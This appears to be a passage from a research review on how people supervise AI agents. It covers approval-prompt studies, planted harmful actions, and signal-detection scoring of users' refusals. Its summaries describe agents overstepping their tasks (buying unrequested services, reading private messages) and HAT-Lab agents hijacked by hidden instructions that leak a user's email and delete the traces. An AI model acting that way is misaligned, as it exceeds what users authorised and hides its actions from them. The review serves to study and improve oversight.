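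The design also makes it hard to separate understanding an action from knowing what the user had authorised. Neither the conventional prompt nor the exact-inputs prompt showed the user's restrictions. Someone who approved sending a file to a prohibited recipient may have understood where it would go but not known or remembered that the user had ruled out that recipient. The log supplied the restrictions and the history together, so it is unclear which reduced harmful approvals.

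Missing information can't be the whole explanation, though. Participants could have recognised some harmful actions from the proposed call and the restrictions, both on the screen, but they still approved 10 of 40 with the log and 7 of 40 with the Ledger. Some may not have read the restrictions, and others may have read them but not cared much about an invented company's rules. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, participants approved 7 of 30 harmful actions with each interface. A failure to work out the consequence is more plausible in those cases, but the numbers are tiny.

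### Approving what nobody asked for

When an agent's unrequested actions are useful, it is more plausible that people approve them because they want them, even if they understand what was proposed. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. The agent sorted out an inbox and calendar, arranged a trip to the airport and finished the travel plans. Eleven actions were necessary for those goals. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

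The participants were US residents who didn't work in the software industry. Each received $10 for a session of about 11 minutes and used one of three permission designs. In the per-action group, 34 people allowed or denied each action. In the screened group, a language model had reviewed the actions beforehand, and 44 people decided only on the ten it passed to them, which included all seven overreach actions. In the standing-rules group, 35 people first chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and the software then applied their rules. The four kinds were spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these kinds and ran without a prompt.

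The per-action group blocked about 60% of the overreach, the screened group 54%, and the standing-rules group 40%. After statistical adjustment, the standing-rules group's rate was 20.1 percentage points below the per-action group's (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points below the screened group's (3.2 to 25.8). After correcting for multiple comparisons, only the difference from the per-action group was reliable.

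Yan randomly assigned people to all three designs at first, but later recruited more people for the standing-rules group alone, to bring it closer in size to the others. The later recruits may have differed from the earlier ones, so Yan repeated the analysis with the initial sample, which had only 16 people in the standing-rules group. The gap from the per-action group was somewhat larger in that sample, at 25.0 points, so the late recruitment doesn't seem to have produced the result.

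The approval rates for individual actions are more revealing than the averages. The figures below are the share of prompts that people approved.

| Unrequested action | Per-action group | Screened group | Standing-rules group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
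| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| **All seven** | **40%** | **46%** | **67%** |

In the per-action group, 30 of 34 people approved the call to the airport, but only 7 approved the public post. It's hard to attribute this gap to comprehension. The same people read both descriptions, which were short and plainly worded, and most adults know what a phone call to an airport involves. They probably approved the call because it seemed helpful and had no downside for them, and refused the post because they didn't want strangers to know they were away. They also approved 94% of the actions that the day's goals required, so they weren't refusing everything that looked unfamiliar.

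Some of the other approvals could involve misunderstanding. The description "Read your recent bank transactions" omits where the agent will store the information and what else it might do with it. Someone who approves the permanent deletion of an old timesheet may assume, without checking, that nobody in payroll needs it. Yan didn't ask participants to predict any outcome, so we can't tell from the data who missed a risk and who foresaw and accepted it. Participants did rate how clearly they understood what each decision allowed or denied. Those ratings didn't differ reliably between the designs, but someone who has overlooked a consequence has no reason to give a low rating.

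### Two standards for a correct decision

Yan evaluated decisions against two standards, which can conflict. *Task authorisation* is whether the assigned task required the action. *Personal preference* is whether the participant wanted the agent to take such an action automatically, ask first, or never do it. For example, the task required booking a $35 ride to the airport, but a careful participant might still want the agent to ask before spending money. The lounge pass was outside the task, but a participant might be glad to have one.

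Task authorisation is the only standard used in the overreach figures, so everyone who approved the call to the airport counts as having made a mistake. But participants read on the consent screen that there were no right or wrong answers, and their instructions were to make decisions "like supervising a new assistant". Nobody told them to refuse actions that the original task left out. In the scenario, the trip and the money were also the participant's own, so a participant who pressed Allow was arguably extending the authorisation rather than failing to enforce it. The invoice case in the Ledger study is different because the user had explicitly said to send only the totals.

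The task's boundary was also rather vague. Yan told participants that the assistant would "get you to the airport". A reasonable person could think this included checking the flight. That person would understand the call and want it, but disagree with the researcher about what the task covered.

To measure preferences, Yan asked everyone about eight general situations before the simulated day began. One question described an assistant that decides to permanently delete an old record "you didn't ask it to touch". People often departed from these answers later. In the standing-rules group, 56 prompts for overreach matched a situation to which the participant had earlier answered "never". Participants approved 24 of these prompts, and 17 of the 35 people approved at least one.

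They may have reconsidered when they saw the details, since a $12 insurance policy is less alarming than an unspecified purchase. But the wording also changed, because the earlier questions about these actions stated that the user hadn't asked for them and the prompts during the day did not. "Permanently delete an old work timesheet" describes the deletion clearly, but the participant has to remember that it was never part of the task. Some people may have approved an action that they would have refused with that reminder. Yan's data can't show how many, but a study could find out by adding "You did not ask for this" to a random half of the prompts.

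The standing-rules group's results give another reason not to infer comprehension from clicks. People in this group chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions in response to prompts. When a prompt included overreach, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the per-action group. Part of that gap is a selection effect, because people who chose "never" for private information didn't see prompts about private messages. Counting every overreach action, including those the rules allowed or blocked automatically, removes this effect. By that measure, 60% went ahead in the standing-rules group and 40% in the per-action group.

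Both groups read the same short descriptions of actions involving insurance and timesheets, but the people who wrote four rules approved more. Writing the rules may have led them to read less carefully and understand less, but they may also have felt that their rules had already dealt with the serious risks. The two designs differed in several ways at once, and Yan concludes that the study can't show why the rule-writers approved more.

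At the end, participants reviewed the actions that had gone ahead and marked each as "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure". The answers would help separate preference from error, but Yan doesn't report them in the paper.

### Recognising a danger and acting on it

Research on phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal information or install harmful software, offers a simple way to measure judgement and action separately. In *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions*, Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis (2016) gave people two separate tasks: deciding whether an email was phishing, and deciding what they would do with it. In one experiment, participants did both tasks, and the researchers varied the task order and whether they told participants the base rate of phishing. In the other, each participant did only one task.

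*Better Beware* (Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis, 2019), a later analysis of the same data, gives the exact questions. In the experiment with both tasks, 152 participants recruited online checked 40 emails on behalf of a fictional office worker. For each email, they answered "Is this a phishing e-mail?" and "What would you do if you received this e-mail?" The possible actions included clicking the link or opening the attachment, replying, archiving, deleting and reporting the email as spam. Participants also gave their confidence as a percentage and rated how bad the consequences would be if the email was phishing and they fell for it.

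Participants behaved cautiously, but they were poor enough at recognising phishing that they remained vulnerable. Their performance differed between judging an email and choosing what to do with it, but telling them the base rate or changing the order of the questions made no such difference. The base-rate result concerns only whether participants knew the rate, not the effect of the rate itself. Participants who expected worse consequences were less willing to treat emails as legitimate. Two people equally able to spot phishing can therefore act differently because one is more worried about being fooled.

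Some researchers nevertheless infer from people's behaviour whether they detected a phishing email. *It's the deceiver and the receiver* (2018) measured how accurately people detected phishing by asking how they would respond to 20 phishing emails and 20 genuine ones. In such a test, a person who deletes any message from an unfamiliar sender would appear to be good at detecting phishing, and only the genuine emails they also deleted would count against them. A person might also delete a phishing email because they believed it was a genuine but boring newsletter.

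An approval study could use almost the same two questions: "Does this action go beyond what the user asked for?" and "Would you allow it?" A participant who answers yes to both recognised the overreach and accepted it. One who answers no to both didn't recognise it, and refused out of caution or because they disliked the action for some other reason. Asking the first question would have made Yan's 30 approvals of the airport call much easier to interpret.

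Understanding isn't always the most useful thing to improve. *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions* (Canfield and Fischhoff, 2018) suggests that changing people's overall tendency to treat emails as phishing or legitimate would bring a greater net benefit than improving their ability to tell the two apart. If the same held for approvals, a warning that made users refuse more often could be worthwhile even if they understood no more. But a researcher who reported the extra refusals as improved comprehension would be wrong about why the warning worked.

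Even when a study asks separate questions, its scores may not predict much outside the study. Canfield, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Replication*, gave the detection task to people who had agreed to have monitoring software on their home computers. Their scores were unrelated to the presence of malicious software, files or web addresses on those computers. *Better Beware* did find that people whose confidence better distinguished their correct judgements from their wrong ones were less likely to have malicious files. Neither result is decisive, because the sample was only 98 people and many things besides email determine what ends up on a computer. But the link with confidence is a reason to collect confidence ratings alongside decisions.

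### When a prediction test points the wrong way

Prediction tasks alone are not enough either, because people can do equally well on a prediction task with two displays and then make better decisions with one of them. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports this pattern in a pair of online experiments. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals along with explanations from a simulated AI, which judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients on each plate. The researchers fixed the AI's accuracy at 75%, so the results concern how people use explanations, not what current AI systems can do.

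For half of the meals, the explanation was a set of photographs of similar plates. For the other half, it was a list of the ingredients that the AI had supposedly recognised. In the first experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide, and the results gave no reason to prefer either explanation. People were right 64% of the time with both. When the explanation contained an error, they were right 40% of the time with the photographs and 41% with the list.

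In the second experiment, 102 different people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendation and explanation. When the recommendation was wrong, those 65 gave the right answer 63% of the time with the photographs but only 48% of the time with the ingredient list. The photographs therefore helped people catch the AI's mistakes, which the prediction task hadn't revealed. People's preferences were also misleading. Most people who made real decisions preferred and trusted the ingredient list, even though it was worse for catching mistakes. In the prediction task, most had preferred the photographs.

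Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is effort. People have to study an explanation to predict the AI's answer from it, but when judging a meal they can ignore the explanation and accept the recommendation. The researchers also had 11 people think aloud during the decision task, and eight preferred the photographs, as the people in the prediction task did. Having to talk about the explanations may have made them pay more attention, but the sample is too small to establish that.

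The comparison is imperfect because the prediction task paid $2 and the decision task $5, and the explanations differed slightly, with only those in the decision task including the AI's recommendation. However, the researchers repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results. A larger difference from approval studies is that participants predicted the AI's judgement, whereas someone approving a deletion needs to predict its effect. Predicting the effect is much closer to what the decision requires, so results from a prediction task about effects may apply better to decisions. But such a task can still show only that a display enables people to understand an action if they try. Researchers need to observe decisions without disturbing them to learn whether people do understand the action when they decide.

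### Which measures tell the explanations apart

Researchers can identify why somebody approved or refused an action from the pattern of answers to several questions, but not from a single answer. This works especially well if participants also decide on a matched version of the action in which one fact makes it harmless. For "Old drafts", the matched version would be a folder of the same name that only the user can open. Hossain and colleagues built matched pairs of harmful and harmless scenarios to test the software behind the Ledger, and researchers could use such pairs with people.

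| Reason for the decision on a harmful, unrequested action | Predicts the outcome correctly? | Says the user asked for it? | Wants it after learning the outcome? | Decision on the matched harmless version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses because of the foreseen harm | Yes | Usually no | No | Allows |
| Refuses from general caution | Often no | Either | Either | Refuses |
| Approves by misunderstanding the effect | No | Either | No | Allows |
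| Approves by mistaking what the user authorised | Yes | Yes | Depends on the true instructions | Allows |
| Approves for the sake of the benefit | Yes | No | Yes | Allows |

The matched version is the main way to tell whether a refusal reflects understanding. A person who refuses to delete the shared folder but allows the deletion of the private one has responded to the relevant fact, that the folder is shared. A person who refuses both may have understood everything and still dislike deletions, so the study also needs the prediction. The matched version helps little with approvals, because almost everyone who approves the harmful action will also approve the harmless one. For approvals, the useful measures are the prediction, the question about authorisation, and the participant's reaction to the outcome.

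That reaction may be unreliable, since people may defend a choice they have already made. Researchers can reduce the problem by describing the outcome to a separate group that made no decision and asking whether they would want it. If 80% of that group would welcome the call to the airport, a high approval rate for the call is unsurprising. If only 10% would welcome the agent reading their bank transactions but 35% of the deciding group approve it, preference can't easily explain the difference.

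Researchers can put these questions to a randomly chosen subset of participants to leave most decisions undisturbed. For the airport call, they would learn much of what they need by asking "Had you asked for this?" and "What did you expect to happen?" Someone who answers that they hadn't asked for the call, but expected the agent to confirm the flight and was glad of it, fully understood the overreach they approved.

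## How are harmful actions planted, and what counts as catching one?

An agent may carry out hundreds of ordinary actions before it proposes a harmful one, so researchers usually write harmful or unauthorised actions themselves and plant them among ordinary ones. They then know the correct decision in advance, but they also determine how hard each action is to catch. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted six different errors in a coding agent's programs and tested each on about a dozen people. Nine of 12 people (75%) fixed the easiest error and one of 12 (8%) fixed the hardest, so a study that planted only one error could have reported either rate.

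### Four kinds of harm

Some planted actions are openly destructive, such as a command to erase a whole project. Anyone who reads and understands the command has enough information to refuse it. Anthropic planted an action of this kind in its study of paid testers, and most of them allowed it. This kind of test shows whether people read prompts at all, but little about whether they can foresee less obvious consequences.

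Other actions do no obvious damage but go beyond the task, like the airport lounge pass in Yan's simulated day. To catch one, a person has to know what the task required. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, planted this kind of overreach in requests for personal data. They asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant. Each person answered 20 questions about whether the assistant could share certain data with a tool, such as a travel-booking service. In five of the questions, the request included data the tool didn't need.

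An action can also be harmful only because of earlier steps, like the message to the auditor in Hossain and colleagues' invoice case. Planting such an action requires a longer set-up, and a participant who approves it may have understood each step but forgotten one.

Harm is often hardest to see when the result is plausible but wrong. In one task by Dissanayake and colleagues, the agent wrote a program to add up members' charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The program ran without trouble and passed the checks that participants had to run, but a member with a $50 charge and a $50 refund would still appear to owe $50.

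Wrong results usually appear in finished work, which people can test in ways they can't test a pending action. For example, someone can run a finished program on a made-up refund. Researchers therefore shouldn't treat a catch rate for finished work as an estimate of how many harmful proposals people would refuse.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, mostly tested people on work the agent had already finished. On their platform, HAT-Lab, people worked with agents that an attacker had turned against them, for example through instructions hidden in a document. Participants asked the agent to rank job candidates, write a medical report or compare travel prices, and it gave them a distorted result. In a few of the nine scenarios, the agent also did something harmful, such as sending out private information, without first asking the participant to approve it.

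Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, came closer to testing approvals. A dark pattern is a page design that steers people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked consent box. The researchers built 16 websites with one dark pattern each. Their 22 participants used eight of the sites themselves and supervised recordings of Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, on the other eight. Letting a recording play counted as approving the agent's actions, and skipping it counted as disagreeing.

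| Study | What the researchers planted | What participants judged | Plants per person | Harmless cases per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Violations of the user's restrictions | Proposed actions | 6 of 12 decisions | 6 |
| Yan | Actions outside the task | Proposed actions | 7 of 18 actions | 11 |
| Wu and colleagues | Requests for unnecessary data | Proposed data sharing | 5 of 20 questions | 15 |
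| Tang and colleagues | Dark patterns on web pages | Recorded actions, as they unfolded | 8 of 8 supervised tasks | None |
| Li and colleagues | Attacks carried out through the agent | Mostly finished work | 3 of 3 tasks | None described |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Errors in code, half of them with a visible failure | Finished work | 4 of 6 tasks | 2 |

### How visible the evidence is

Researchers also choose where to put the evidence of harm. For "Old drafts", they could write "shared with five people" on the prompt, list the people in a panel the participant has to open, or leave the information out.

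A planted harmful action can't measure comprehension if participants have no way to tell it from a harmless one. Suppose deleting a shared folder is harmful and deleting a private one is not, but the prompt looks identical in both cases and participants have no other source of information. If 30% of people refuse to delete the private folder, about 30% will refuse to delete the shared one too, however well they understand deletions and shared drives. That 30% reflects only their general caution.

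A simple check is to give a few careful people the same screens and unlimited time, tell them that one of two proposals is harmful, and see whether they can pick it out. This won't show how many ordinary participants will succeed. Dissanayake and colleagues' pilot gave no sign that some of the errors they planted would turn out to be so much harder to catch than others.

The harmful actions in HAT-Lab varied a good deal in how much evidence they left. In one scenario, the agent copied health details from a medical appointment into a flight booking, where anyone who read the form could see them. In another, it sent private information from the user's email to an attacker, then deleted both the attacker's message and its own reply, which left much less for a participant to notice in the mailbox afterwards.

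Li and colleagues showed different participants different warnings about the agent, and how much a stronger warning helped depended on the scenario. When the agent wrote cover letters, 6% of people who saw the weakest warning noticed something odd, compared with 40% of those who saw the strongest. In the email scenario, the shares were 9% and 15%. The researchers attribute the difference to the effort of checking, since an odd detail in a letter is easy to verify. That is plausible, but the evidence may also have been harder to find in the mailbox. To separate the two explanations, they would need to know what a participant could have discovered with enough time.

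### When the harmful action appears, and how many there are

A participant who has just caught a harmful action is likely to check the next action more closely. Dissanayake and colleagues planted two kinds of errors, silent ones that passed the required checks and visible ones that failed them with a comment explaining the problem. People fixed a silent error in 12 of 24 tasks when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when they completed a task with correct code in between.

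Those 11 tasks came from just six people, and the two groups of tasks contained different errors. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for each error's difficulty, but they call the result suggestive. If the effect is real, it fades quickly. Overall, people fixed 39% of silent errors before a visible failure and 40% after one.

Feedback probably had a longer effect. After three tasks, participants saw how their programs had performed, then did three more. They fixed 28% of the silent errors in the first half and 51% in the second. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but one participant said that failing a task they thought they'd passed had made them suspect "a trap in the questions". In the second half, the study was measuring people who expected errors.

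The cleanest measurement is therefore each person's response to their first planted action, but this takes many participants. If 100 people see one plant each and 30 catch it, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 21% to 39%. Giving each person six plants produces 600 decisions for the same recruitment cost, but the estimate is less precise than one from 600 different people, because somebody who refuses everything affects six results. Repeated plants also give participants more chances to work out what the study is about, and can make harmful actions much more common than in ordinary use.

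A sensible compromise is to give each participant several planted harmful actions, vary their positions and report results for the first one separately. If the harmful action always comes last, participants can learn to distrust the last step without understanding it. Yan used two orders for the day's 18 actions, so the result is less likely to be due to one action's position.

### Matched pairs

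Participants may recognise even a well-timed planted action by an irrelevant feature, such as the word "delete". Matched pairs, like the shared and private versions of "Old drafts", prevent this because the two actions differ only in the fact that makes one harmful.

In the invoice case, both versions would have the same recipient, file name and number of earlier steps. In the harmful version, the agent copies raw invoice rows into the file. In the harmless one, it copies the summary totals the user agreed to send. The participant can tell them apart only by checking what went into the file and remembering the user's instruction.

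It's usually best to show each person only one version of each action, since seeing both makes the difference obvious. For example, half the participants get the harmful invoice file and the harmless "Old drafts" folder, and the other half get the reverse. Everyone then sees the same number of harmful actions, and researchers can compare the two versions of each action across groups.

Suppose 60% of people refuse to delete the shared folder and 50% refuse to delete the private one. The catch rate is 60%, but the fact that colleagues use the shared folder changed the decision for only about 10% of people. Without the private folder for comparison, the researchers might have credited all 60% with spotting the danger.

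Dissanayake and colleagues used a similar design. Different participants got the same programming task with code that was correct, contained a silent error or contained a visible error. But the paper doesn't report how often people changed correct code because they thought it was wrong, so it loses the design's main benefit for judging their decisions. Yan's study includes harmless actions, but they aren't matched to the harmful ones. Booking a ride to the airport differs from buying a lounge pass in many ways besides whether the task required it.

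### Refusing, noticing and explaining

There are three common standards for what counts as catching a planted action. A participant can refuse the action, notice that something is odd, or correctly say what is wrong. For "Old drafts", these would be clicking the refuse button, remarking that the deletion "seems a bit off", and pointing out that five colleagues would lose their files.

Refusing a harmful action prevents the damage, but a correct explanation of the action is the best evidence that a participant understood it, provided the researchers don't ask for more than a user needs to know.

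HAT-Lab shows how much the result depends on what counts as catching an attack. In trials before the study, the attacks had worked 98.9% of the time with the model Li and colleagues used. They analysed 303 participants, each of whom completed three of the nine scenarios with a live agent and then answered a neutral question about whether they had noticed "anything unusual or questionable" in the agent's output. Both "yes" and "unsure" counted as noticing. Anyone who gave either answer described what had seemed wrong, and the researchers judged whether the description correctly identified the attack.

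Each participant got one of three warnings. The weakest was a single notice at the start, and 8.6% of those who got it reported noticing something odd. The figure rose to 20.0% with a reminder beside each of the agent's replies, and to 25.0% with an alert that interrupted people when the output looked suspicious.

Far fewer people could explain the attack. The paper's introduction and conclusion give 2.7% as the overall identification rate, but the results section gives 2.7% for the weakest warning and 17.2% for the strongest. The results section calls these perception rates, but they fit only as identification rates, because the paper's table gives 8.6% and 25.0% for perception. If they are identification rates, 2.7% can't also be the overall rate, because the weakest and strongest groups alone would bring the overall rate to at least 5%.

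The paper also reports conflicting group sizes. According to the text, random assignment produced balanced groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but the results table lists 183 people with the weakest warning and 60 with each of the others. The overall noticing rate of 14.1% matches the sizes in the table, while the sizes in the text would give about 18%. An even random split would almost never put 183 of 303 people in one group. If the table is right, something other than chance probably affected who got which warning, which makes the comparison between warnings less reliable.

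These percentages also seem more likely to be shares of completed tasks than of people. In another analysis, Li and colleagues compare 85 participants who perceived an attack with 218 who didn't, which would mean that 28% of people noticed something at least once, a higher rate than those reported here.

The larger weakness is that the paper describes no participants who worked with an uncompromised agent. Some people would find something questionable in any long AI output, and "unsure" is an easy answer to give. If 6% would say "yes" or "unsure" about a normal agent, a noticing rate of 8.6% would be close to no detection. In addition, a participant who reports something unusual after seeing the alert may only be repeating the warning.

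Participants' explanations counted as correct only if they described how the attack worked, which may be too strict a test of comprehension. A traveller who says "this price is too high, I'll check it elsewhere" has understood enough to avoid the harm, even if they don't know that someone tampered with one of the agent's tools.

Still, performance would be poor even after correcting for any plausible number of scoring problems. Most people evidently accepted the distorted results without suspecting anything. It is much less clear whether they would have approved the same harms if a prompt had shown them what the agent was about to do.

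### Refusing without noticing

Tang and colleagues found that people avoided more manipulation when supervising the agent than when using the websites themselves, but reported noticing it less often. Participants said they hadn't noticed a dark pattern 59% of the time when working alone and 66% of the time when supervising. With 22 people, that difference could easily be chance, but it doesn't suggest that people avoided more manipulation because they recognized it better.

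The participants' own accounts offer another explanation. They often abandoned a task because the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. They therefore avoided the manipulation even if they never identified it, but they also gave up the whole task. Because every website contained a dark pattern, the study can't show how often people would have abandoned a site without one.

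Tang and colleagues write that supervised participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of 16 tasks, but their table shows higher avoidance in only ten. Avoidance was lower in two tasks and unchanged in four, where everyone had already avoided the manipulation without the agent.

The agent's own behaviour probably explains some of the avoidance. In an earlier test on the same websites, Operator avoided 11 of the dark patterns on its own and stopped to ask for confirmation on the other five. If the recordings showed the same behaviour, a participant could avoid most of the dark patterns by letting the recording play. The five where Operator stopped are the closest to approval prompts. For those five, the average avoidance rate was 33% when people worked alone and 54% when they supervised, but each rate being averaged comes from only about 11 people.

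### Noticing without refusing

In the data-permission study, Wu and colleagues measured what people believed separately from what they allowed. They first asked participants which data the assistant would need for a task, and later asked whether it could share particular items. Participants could allow or refuse sharing, either always or just once.

| Did the tool need the data? | Did the participant think so? | How often they allowed sharing |
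|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 89% |
| Yes | No | 67% |
| No | Yes | 78% |
| No | No | 38% |

When people correctly judged that the data was unnecessary, they still allowed the assistant to share it 38% of the time. If the researchers had counted only refusals, they would have concluded that these people missed the problem. Some may not have minded sharing a harmless detail, and others may have assumed that the assistant knew better.

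People who wrongly thought the data was necessary shared it about twice as often as those who knew it wasn't, but the researchers didn't assign those beliefs at random. People may find it easier to recognise that a tool doesn't need their most sensitive information, which they would be reluctant to share anyway, so sensitivity could explain some of the difference. Participants were also probably more careful than usual, because they had already answered questions about their attitudes to privacy and every permission question carried a warning about unnecessary data.

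The ground truth is debatable in places. Wu and colleagues decided what data each tool needed when they designed it, and counted refusing to share any of it as a mistake. People refused to share a child's name 65% of the time when a tool supposedly needed it. The researchers acknowledge that a made-up name would sometimes have worked as well, in which case refusing to share the real one was reasonable.

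### Where people lose track of the problem

Dissanayake and colleagues examined whether people noticed an error and also reconstructed what they did, using their messages to the agent, the tests they ran and the changes they made. The 36 participants completed 71 tasks that had a silent error and a recorded outcome. They had heard at the start that the required checks covered only basic functionality.

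| What the participant did | Number of tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked the code in some way beyond the required check | 65 |
| Tested something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more errors in other ways, for a total of 28, or 39%. The biggest drop was from tasks where people checked anything at all to tasks where they checked something relevant. In 23 tasks, people only reran the supplied example or told the agent to "check" its work. Neither would necessarily reveal the missing refunds, but entering a charge and an equal refund would. In five tasks, people produced a result that exposed the error but didn't realise what it meant.

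These counts depend on some judgement. A second researcher independently coded about a quarter of the material and agreed with the first 75% of the time. Fixing an error also takes more understanding than deciding whether to approve an action, since a user can refuse a bad deletion without knowing how to repair the agent's plan. Participants recognised what was wrong slightly more often than they fixed it.

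Python skill appeared to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. With the weakest warning in HAT-Lab, people with technical expertise noticed slightly less than others (6.8% against 9.6%). Li and colleagues call this an "expert's paradox", but the gap is too small to mean much in groups of 69 and 114. Expertise may also help mainly when the evidence is in material the expert knows how to read. Programming skill can help someone find a missing refund in code, but is less useful for spotting a distorted price comparison.

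Confidence was a poor guide to whether people had fixed an error. They failed to fix 43 silent errors, and for 34 of those they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.1 when they fixed the error and 3.5 when they didn't. But they gave those ratings after finishing, so finding and fixing a bug may have made them feel they had been more thorough.

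The researchers also looked for signs of careful oversight that didn't depend on self-reports, using glasses that tracked participants' gaze and a watch that recorded heart and breathing data. Across the whole group, participants fixed their gaze on fewer points per minute in tasks where they repaired the error. But among the 16 people who repaired one silent error and missed another, the pattern reversed. None of the watch's measures reliably distinguished success from failure, or correct code from faulty code.

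Time was a better indicator. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent error and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. They also went without typing for 62% of the time in the successful tasks, compared with 43% in the others. They may have been reading or thinking during those pauses, but keystroke logs can't confirm it.

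## How should correct and mistaken decisions be scored together?

Researchers need to score refusals of harmful actions together with refusals of harmless ones, because someone who refuses everything catches every harmful action. The share of all decisions that were right is a poor measure of how well people spot harm, because it also depends on how readily they refuse. Suppose half of an agent's proposals are harmful. One user catches 84% of the harmful ones and refuses 16% of the harmless ones, so she is right 84% of the time. Another catches 98% but refuses half of the harmless ones, so he is right 74% of the time. Under the standard model of such decisions, the two are equally good at spotting harm, and he scores lower only because he is quicker to refuse.

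That model is signal detection theory, which psychologists first used in studies of perception, such as tests of whether people could hear a tone. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains the formulas and lists many other uses, including medical diagnosis, lie detection and jury decisions.

### How suspicion becomes a refusal

The theory assumes that each proposal arouses some amount of suspicion in a person, who refuses it when the suspicion passes a threshold. Harmful proposals arouse more suspicion on average, but not every time. A neatly worded request to send out private data may seem fine, while a routine clean-up command may look alarming. If we drew one bell curve of suspicion for harmless proposals and another for harmful ones, the two would overlap.

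A person can catch more harmful actions by lowering their threshold for refusing, but they will then refuse more harmless ones too. They can avoid this only if the curves for harmful and harmless actions move further apart, for instance when a better prompt shows who else uses a folder.

Discrimination, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. It is measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely each curve spreads. A d′ of zero means that the person can't tell harmful actions from harmless ones. The criterion, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the two peaks to the threshold. It is positive when the person leans towards allowing actions and negative when they lean towards refusing.

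Nobody can observe suspicion directly, but the two refusal rates show where the threshold cuts each curve. The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, namely the point that has that percentage of the curve below it, counted in standard deviations from the average. Half of the curve lies below the average, so z(50%) is 0. Similarly, z(84%) is about 1, z(16%) is about −1 and z(98%) is about 2. Spreadsheet programs have a function for this. The formulas are then:

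d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false refusal rate)

c = −½[z(catch rate) + z(false refusal rate)]

For the first user above, d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2 and c is 0. For the second, d′ is 2 − 0 = 2, but c is −1. Some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, so readers need to check which sign convention a paper uses.

A change in criterion and a decline in discrimination need different remedies. Stanislaw and Todorov describe factory inspectors, who often detect fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. The cause is usually a change in criterion, and remedies for this would fail if declining discrimination were the cause. Similarly, if a user catches fewer harmful actions late in the day because their criterion has changed, a clearer prompt may not help.

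*AgentAbstain* (2026) gives a clear example, although it tested whether language models, not people, declined tasks they shouldn't carry out. The newer of two generations of DeepSeek's models told the tasks apart about as well as the older one (d′ was 1.32, up from 1.27) but was more likely to act (c was 0.76, up from 0.49).

### The Ledger study, rescored

Hossain and colleagues don't report d′ or c for their four approval interfaces, but their counts are enough to calculate both. With the conventional prompt, people refused 45.0% of harmful proposals and 8.3% of harmless ones (z = −0.126 and −1.383), which gives a d′ of about 1.26 and a c of about 0.75. With the Ledger, people refused 75.8% of harmful proposals and 14.2% of harmless ones (z = 0.701 and −1.073), which gives a d′ of about 1.77 and a c of about 0.19.

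| Interface | Catch rate | False refusal rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact inputs | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Chronological log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Ledger | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 |

A d′ value is easier to understand as accuracy on a simpler task, in which a person sees one harmful and one harmless proposal side by side and picks the harmful one. A d′ of 1.26 would mean picking correctly about 81% of the time, and a d′ of 1.77 would mean about 90%.

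People with the Ledger therefore discriminated better than people with the conventional prompt, and they were also readier to refuse. Both differences contributed to the rise in the catch rate from 45% to 76%. If people with the Ledger had refused only 8.3% of harmless proposals, the theory predicts that they would have caught about 65% of the harmful ones. On this estimate, about 20 of the 31 percentage points come from better discrimination, and the other 11 come from a greater readiness to refuse, which also increased false refusals.

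That split is very uncertain. Even if every decision had come from a different person, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in d′ would run from just below zero to about 1.1. The increase in false refusals, from 10 to 17 out of 120, could also be chance. The rise in the catch rate is too large to attribute to chance, but the study is too small to show how much of it came from better judgement.

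### When the formula misleads

The calculation above also pools 20 people per interface as if they were one person. Stanislaw and Todorov accept pooling only for people with similar discrimination and similar criteria. For example, a trusting user who refuses 50% of harmful actions and 2% of harmless ones has a d′ of about 2, as does a wary user who refuses 98% and 50%. Their pooled refusal rates are 74% and 26%, which give a d′ of only about 1.3.

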